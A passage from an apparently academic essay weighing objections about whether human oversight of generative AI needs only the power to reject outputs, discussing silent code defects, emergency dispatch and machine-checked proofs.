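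If taste has no fixed standard, a person's dissatisfaction with a poster may tell us little about software that has to meet a specification. PaintCopilot says that several different strokes could be a good way to continue a painting, so similarity to one recorded stroke doesn't show whether another is artistically valid. This is a fair objection to using everyday dissatisfaction as evidence. It is weaker against the copying experiments, in which the goal stayed on the screen, and it doesn't apply to the silent defects, which broke written requirements.

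Safety may also require only the power to reject a bad output. Sterz and colleagues give this some support. They say a factory robot's operator might need a stop button or manual control, and an admissions committee might only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation. Neither has to steer the system towards an ideal result. On this view, the steerability gap is a problem for artists and has little to do with safety.

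That holds when doing nothing is safe and the person can recognise a bad output in time. Neither condition always holds. The programmers whose code had silent defects were free to reject it, but most of the time they didn't know they should. An ambulance dispatcher who rejects an AI's plan still needs another within seconds. If the dispatcher can't get a better one from the system or make one by hand, they may have to accept a plan they distrust. Steering matters for safety too in such cases, which are not among the examples Sterz and colleagues give.

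The best objection is that other tasks offer tests that pictures lack. Terry and colleagues note that an assistant can run code in a safe environment and show the result, while no test can show whether a fox looks slightly guilty. With such tests, even a long, hidden output can be easier to check than a picture. They also mention the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which 12 referees couldn't certify after four years. In 2014 a team led by Thomas Hales, who co-wrote the original proof, completed a version that a computer could check step by step.

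So the conclusion holds only where no test covers what matters. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had tests, and a pass may even have reassured them that wrong code was right. A proof checker is far more thorough, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. A person still has to check that the theorem is the one they meant, just as the marketing manager needed to notice that clay was missing from the prompt.
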